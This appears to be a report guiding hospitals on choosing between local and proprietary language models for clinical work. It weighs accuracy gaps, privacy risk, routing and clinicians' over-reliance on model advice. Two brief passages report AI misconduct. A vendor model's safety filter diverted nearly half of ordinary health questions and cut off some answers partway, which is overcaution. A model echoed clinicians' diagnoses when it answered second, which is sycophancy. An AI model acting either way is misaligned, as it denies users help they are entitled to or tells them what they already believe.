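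Sending only the low-probability answers to a stronger external model does little to protect privacy, because that model has to read the report to answer. At least 89% of the reports had one or more answers that needed the stronger model, so a hospital would still send nearly every patient's text outside. Using a second local model would avoid that, but it has to be clearly better than the first. When the low-probability answers went to a local 9B model instead, accuracy never rose above 92.7%.

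Routing by probability also misses wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability. For example, the 4B model wrongly labelled bone as "not involved" in reports where the surgeon had removed no bone. Its answers about bone were right only half the time, but their average probability was about 85%.

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) describes a system that used two copies of the same model, both of which could run in the hospital. A 4-bit copy accepted or rejected facts and answers extracted from patient descriptions, and passed uncertain decisions to the uncompressed original. With a target of at most 5% disagreement between the copies, the 4-bit copies passed on between 1.1% and 20.2% of decisions, depending on which of the eleven models was used.

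The compressed Qwen2.5-72B needed 43 GB of memory, compared with 146 GB for the original. The original has to stay available for the cases passed to it, so a hospital that hosts both needs more memory than it would for the original alone. The compressed copies were also slow in this test. The arrangement makes most sense where several departments with small machines share one large server. Lazem and Teahan measured whether the copies agreed, which doesn't show that either was right.

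Outside medicine, *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that routing between two models beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on five general benchmarks. Allowing a third or fourth model did not improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons, so a hospital should try two models before adding more. None of these three tests covered diagnosis or treatment, where it matters most whether routing works.

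Some designs remove private details from a question before sending it to an outside model. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes PAPILLON, in which a local Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the question, sends it to a stronger model and adapts the reply. PAPILLON kept the quality of the answer for 85.5% of questions and leaked 7.5% of the private information, but it was tested on ordinary chatbot questions.

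Identifying details are harder to remove from medical questions. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who takes aspirin, had a stent fitted at a named hospital three months ago and wants advice on exercise. Together, those details could identify the patient even without a name, but a model that receives none of them cannot give useful advice. The privacy score in *Need to Know* (2026) counts only the sensitive details that a task does not require, so a rewritten question could get a perfect score and still identify someone.

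The cases that are hardest for a local model will often be rare diseases, and a rare diagnosis makes a patient easier to identify. A hospital that sends hard cases to an external model should therefore have a contract that covers identifiable data, and treat removing identifying details as an extra precaution.

### Counting the extra errors

A hospital can estimate what it gives up by choosing the less accurate of two models:

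extra uncaught errors = cases × accuracy gap × share of errors that clinicians miss

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases a year and its clinicians catch 80% of the model's wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B, which fits on one graphics card, scored 5.3 percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the published radiology cases. That gap would lead to 10,000 × 0.053 × 0.2 = 106 extra uncaught errors a year. Qwen-3.5, which needs a large server, scored 0.7 points below GPT-5.2 in the simulated consultations, which would lead to 14 extra uncaught errors. These two estimates come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, and the uncertainty range for the second runs from about 40 fewer uncaught errors to 60 more.

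The formula assumes that clinicians catch the same share of both models' errors. On the radiology figures, clinicians who caught 80% of errors would miss 270 of Gemma's 1,350 and 164 of Gemini's 820. If they trusted Gemini more and caught only 67% of its errors, they would miss about 270, as many as with Gemma.

Not every uncaught error harms a patient, and the formula also leaves out the clinician's own mistakes. A better model can correct some of those, so a hospital should count them when it tests the models.

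### How often clinicians catch a model's errors

An 80% catch rate for physician review is optimistic. The most encouraging result comes from a very small test in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, where an audit of 50 drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

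Larger studies found lower detection rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and another in which clinicians who had the source document beside them noticed 50.4% of omissions. When radiologists looked for missing words in reports, an easier task, the best caught 92% and the worst 42%.

Unlike a proofreader, a physician judging a model's diagnosis may have no source to check it against. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an answer with citations from a system built on the open-weight Llama 4 Scout. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in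 only 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These samples are small, but the result is a warning for hospitals that rely on citations as a safeguard. A physician who opens the source should check that it applies to this patient and doesn't just mention the disease.

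The format of the advice matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists GPT-4's advice in different forms. When its diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of assessments after seeing a single suggestion, and in about 30% after seeing step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, they gave the wrong first choice as their diagnosis in 63% to 80% of assessments.

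Some of those radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, could check this because their software also recorded suggestions hidden from the physician. When the suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but the 38.8% shows that counting every match greatly overstates how often a model misleads people.

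Experience and training do not fully protect clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which false suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received advice with errors planted in half the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice.

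These were experiments, and several used far more wrong advice than a good model would give. They don't establish a single catch rate for daily work, so a hospital should try several:

| Share of errors clinicians catch | Extra uncaught errors, 5.3-point gap | Extra uncaught errors, 0.7-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 106 | 14 |
| 50% | 265 | 35 |
| 30% | 371 | 49 |

Better checking can reduce missed errors more than a better model can. Clinicians would miss 270 errors a year with Gemma if they caught 80% of them, but 410 with Gemini if they caught only half.

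Clinicians can check a model's answer better if they record their own before seeing it. The ethics committee in Mainz required this of the tumour board that Buhr and colleagues studied. The model should not see the clinician's answer either. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. Having clinicians record their answer first is not enough on its own, though. The physicians in Chanda's study did so and still gave up a third of their right answers when the model was wrong.

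### Weighing errors against a data breach

The privacy side of the comparison has a similar formula:

expected records exposed = yearly chance of a breach × records within its reach

A vendor that keeps prompts for 30 days would hold about 820 of the hospital's 10,000 yearly cases at any time. If using the vendor adds a 1% chance each year that someone takes all of them, an average of about 8 patients' cases would be exposed each year. The hospital could avoid this risk by running Gemma on one card, but it would accept 106 extra uncaught errors. That makes sense only if an exposed case is at least about 13 times as bad as an uncaught error. With Qwen-3.5, which would add 14 errors, an exposed case would have to be nearly twice as bad.

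The 1% is an assumption, because published breach counts do not give a rate for prompts that AI vendors hold. A thief would find far less under a zero-retention contract. A local server has its own risk, and one that logs every prompt for three years would hold 30,000 cases.

Averages also don't show how harm is distributed among patients. A breach exposes hundreds of people at once, and patients who hear of it may withhold information from their doctors. Someone whose psychiatric history is exposed can lose a job, while a wrong answer about a mild rash may do no harm. Still, if a hospital has a sound contract and its own tests confirm a gap of several percentage points in diagnostic accuracy, the less accurate model's extra errors seem likely to outweigh the extra breach risk for most patients. If the gap is under a point, or the model only looks up facts that a clinician can check, the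 hospital can reasonably choose based on privacy.

### Six steps

A hospital should take these steps in order, because each one shortens the list of candidates for the next.

1. Define the use. Write down what text goes in, what comes out, who checks it, how quickly they need it and what happens if it is wrong.

2. Exclude unlawful arrangements. Check the privacy contract, the place of processing, the device rules, the model's licence and the vendor's own terms on clinical use. An excellent score cannot rescue an arrangement that fails here.

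3. Set a minimum accuracy before seeing any results. The hospital can start from the number of extra uncaught errors it would accept and work backwards. If it would accept 20 in 10,000 cases and expects clinicians to catch half, the largest tolerable gap is 20 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5), or 0.4 percentage points. Confirming so small a margin would take about 49,000 shared test cases, if only one model is right in 10% of them. A hospital that cannot run such a test should narrow the use to tasks where clinicians can check the answer, or choose the stronger model. It should also set a separate limit for dangerous errors, because an average can hide them.

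4. Test the candidates on local records, in the exact form the hospital will use. Another small model in Mallick and Roy's study named the tumour stage correctly in 49% of a sample of reports when it received 25 questions at once, and in 85% when it received two. Clinicians should answer the same cases unaided, so that the hospital can count four outcomes: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. Two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how many clinicians' errors they would catch.

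5. Compare the cost of the candidates that pass, including engineers and the time clinicians spend checking. The cheapest model that fails step 4 is not a bargain.

6. Plan monitoring and a fallback. Staff should review a regular sample of answers, since users report few errors on their own. A named person should be able to switch the tool off, and any important change of version should trigger a new test. The fallback may be another tested model or simply the way staff worked before.

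Amoei and colleagues go further on step 4 and would reject a model if it and the clinicians fail on the same cases more than 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. In their worked example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so chance alone would make both wrong in about 7 cases per thousand, but both are wrong in 15. The idea is sound, but they calculate that a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals should use the four counts to find risky groups of patients, not to decide whether a model passes.

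The vendor's service may already include the fallback in step 6. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* reports that Claude Fable 5, in its first release, passed 48.6% of 500 consumer health questions to another model and stopped partway through 21 more answers. Anthropic has since released newer versions, but a hospital should test the live service with its own questions before relying on it.

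### A university hospital with its own data centre

This hospital should run a large open-weight model on its own server for searching records, summarising and drafting, and keep a contract with a vendor of a proprietary model for difficult diagnoses. It has engineers, and research work to fill the server's idle hours, and the Brussels deployment shows that running a model locally is feasible.

Physicians should choose when to use the outside model, at least until the hospital has tested automatic routing on its own cases. They should record their own diagnosis before consulting it, and the software should send only the parts of the record needed to answer the question.

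If the local model does as well as the proprietary one on hard cases in the hospital's tests, the hospital can drop the outside contract. If it would have to buy the server mainly to run the local model, or depends on a single engineer, it should use hosted models for everything except its most sensitive records.

### A small hospital whose records already sit in a vendor's cloud

For an organization with a small IT team and a hosted record system, the best choice is usually a proprietary model inside that system. The supplier already holds patients' full charts, so processing some of that text there adds little privacy risk. Moving the text to a local server would create a second copy for the IT team to protect, and a model small enough to run on one graphics card would probably be less accurate at diagnosis.

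The hospital should confirm that its agreement covers the AI service and every company that helps provide it. It should also ask for notice of model changes and the right to run its own test cases.

A hospital should choose a different model if the supplier wants to train on its prompts or cannot explain where they go. An open-weight model run by a contracted host would give the hospital more control without requiring it to maintain a machine. The hospital may be justified in using a local model for notes from a psychiatric or sexual health unit, even if it uses the supplier's model elsewhere.

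### A clinic without reliable internet

For a clinic that cannot reach the cloud, the realistic choice is a small open-weight model on a notebook or a computer with a single graphics card. This holds even if the clinic has frequent power cuts or no IT staff, the conditions under which Nahm and colleagues recommend the cloud. The clinic should use the model to find passages in stored guidelines, draft letters and structure notes. It should not rely on the model for diagnosis or treatment, because specialists often marked small models' advice as hazardous. It should also test the model in the language its staff write in.

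Staff can save difficult questions for a specialist or a stronger model until the connection returns, but this will miss cases that nobody recognises as difficult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, describes a child with a cough and abdominal pain whose notes contained no bowel diagnosis. The clinician found and treated a bowel problem only after the model flagged the child's chronic soiling. The model's advice led to major changes in 13% of encounters in the study, and a clinic that asks only about difficult cases would lose some of that benefit.

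If the clinic had a dependable connection, a hosted tool that checks every visit, like Penda's, would be better, provided it answers quickly and the clinic can still work when the connection fails. The choice would also change if a small model performed well on the clinic's own cases without needing a connection.

### Bulk extraction for a registry

A registry should use fixed rules for simple, standard phrases and a local open-weight model for the rest. Registries process large volumes of text, must keep the same method for years and can wait overnight for answers. Mansuri and colleagues consider registries a good use of small fine-tuned models for much the same reasons.

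*Who labels best?* used rules to label CT reports about blood clots in the lungs and sent only the rules' failures to a language model. Rules alone reached an F1 of 0.81, and adding a language model raised the median F1 to 0.99. The typical open-weight model corrected 88.1% of the failures and the typical proprietary one 91.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The registry should have the model copy out measurements and let ordinary code sort them into categories. Mallick and Roy's 4B model had to do both at once, and it identified only about half of the tumours that had invaded deeper than 10 mm. Having a person review every answer with a probability below 0.95 would have raised that model's accuracy to 99.3%, but would have meant checking about ten answers per report. It is more practical to check the fields that matter most and a random sample of the others, including high-probability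 answers.

For a one-off job of a few thousand reports, a contracted API would probably cost less than setting up a local machine. A registry could also justify using an API if no local model can extract an essential field well enough. It couldn't use an API if the records were held in a secure research environment.

### A physician acting alone

A physician who owns her practice should use a strong proprietary model under a contract that covers patient data and forbids its sale. She has no colleague nearby to question a doubtful answer, so accuracy matters more to her than to a hospital team, and she is unlikely to have time to maintain a server. She should write down her own diagnosis before consulting the model, send it only the information the question requires, and read the cited source before changing her mind.

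An employed physician has fewer options. She should use the tool her hospital has approved. If there is none, she should ask only general questions or questions that have been properly de-identified.

A psychiatrist might reasonably decide the other way. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes an app that can run in the cloud or entirely on the device, and recommends the on-device mode for all psychiatric uses. That is a sensible default for drafting and organising notes. It is harder to defend for a question about an unfamiliar drug reaction, where a weak answer from the local model could do more harm than sending a well-protected question to the cloud. Any physician who cannot get an acceptable contract should also keep identifiable text on her own machine, and take hard diagnostic questions to a colleague.
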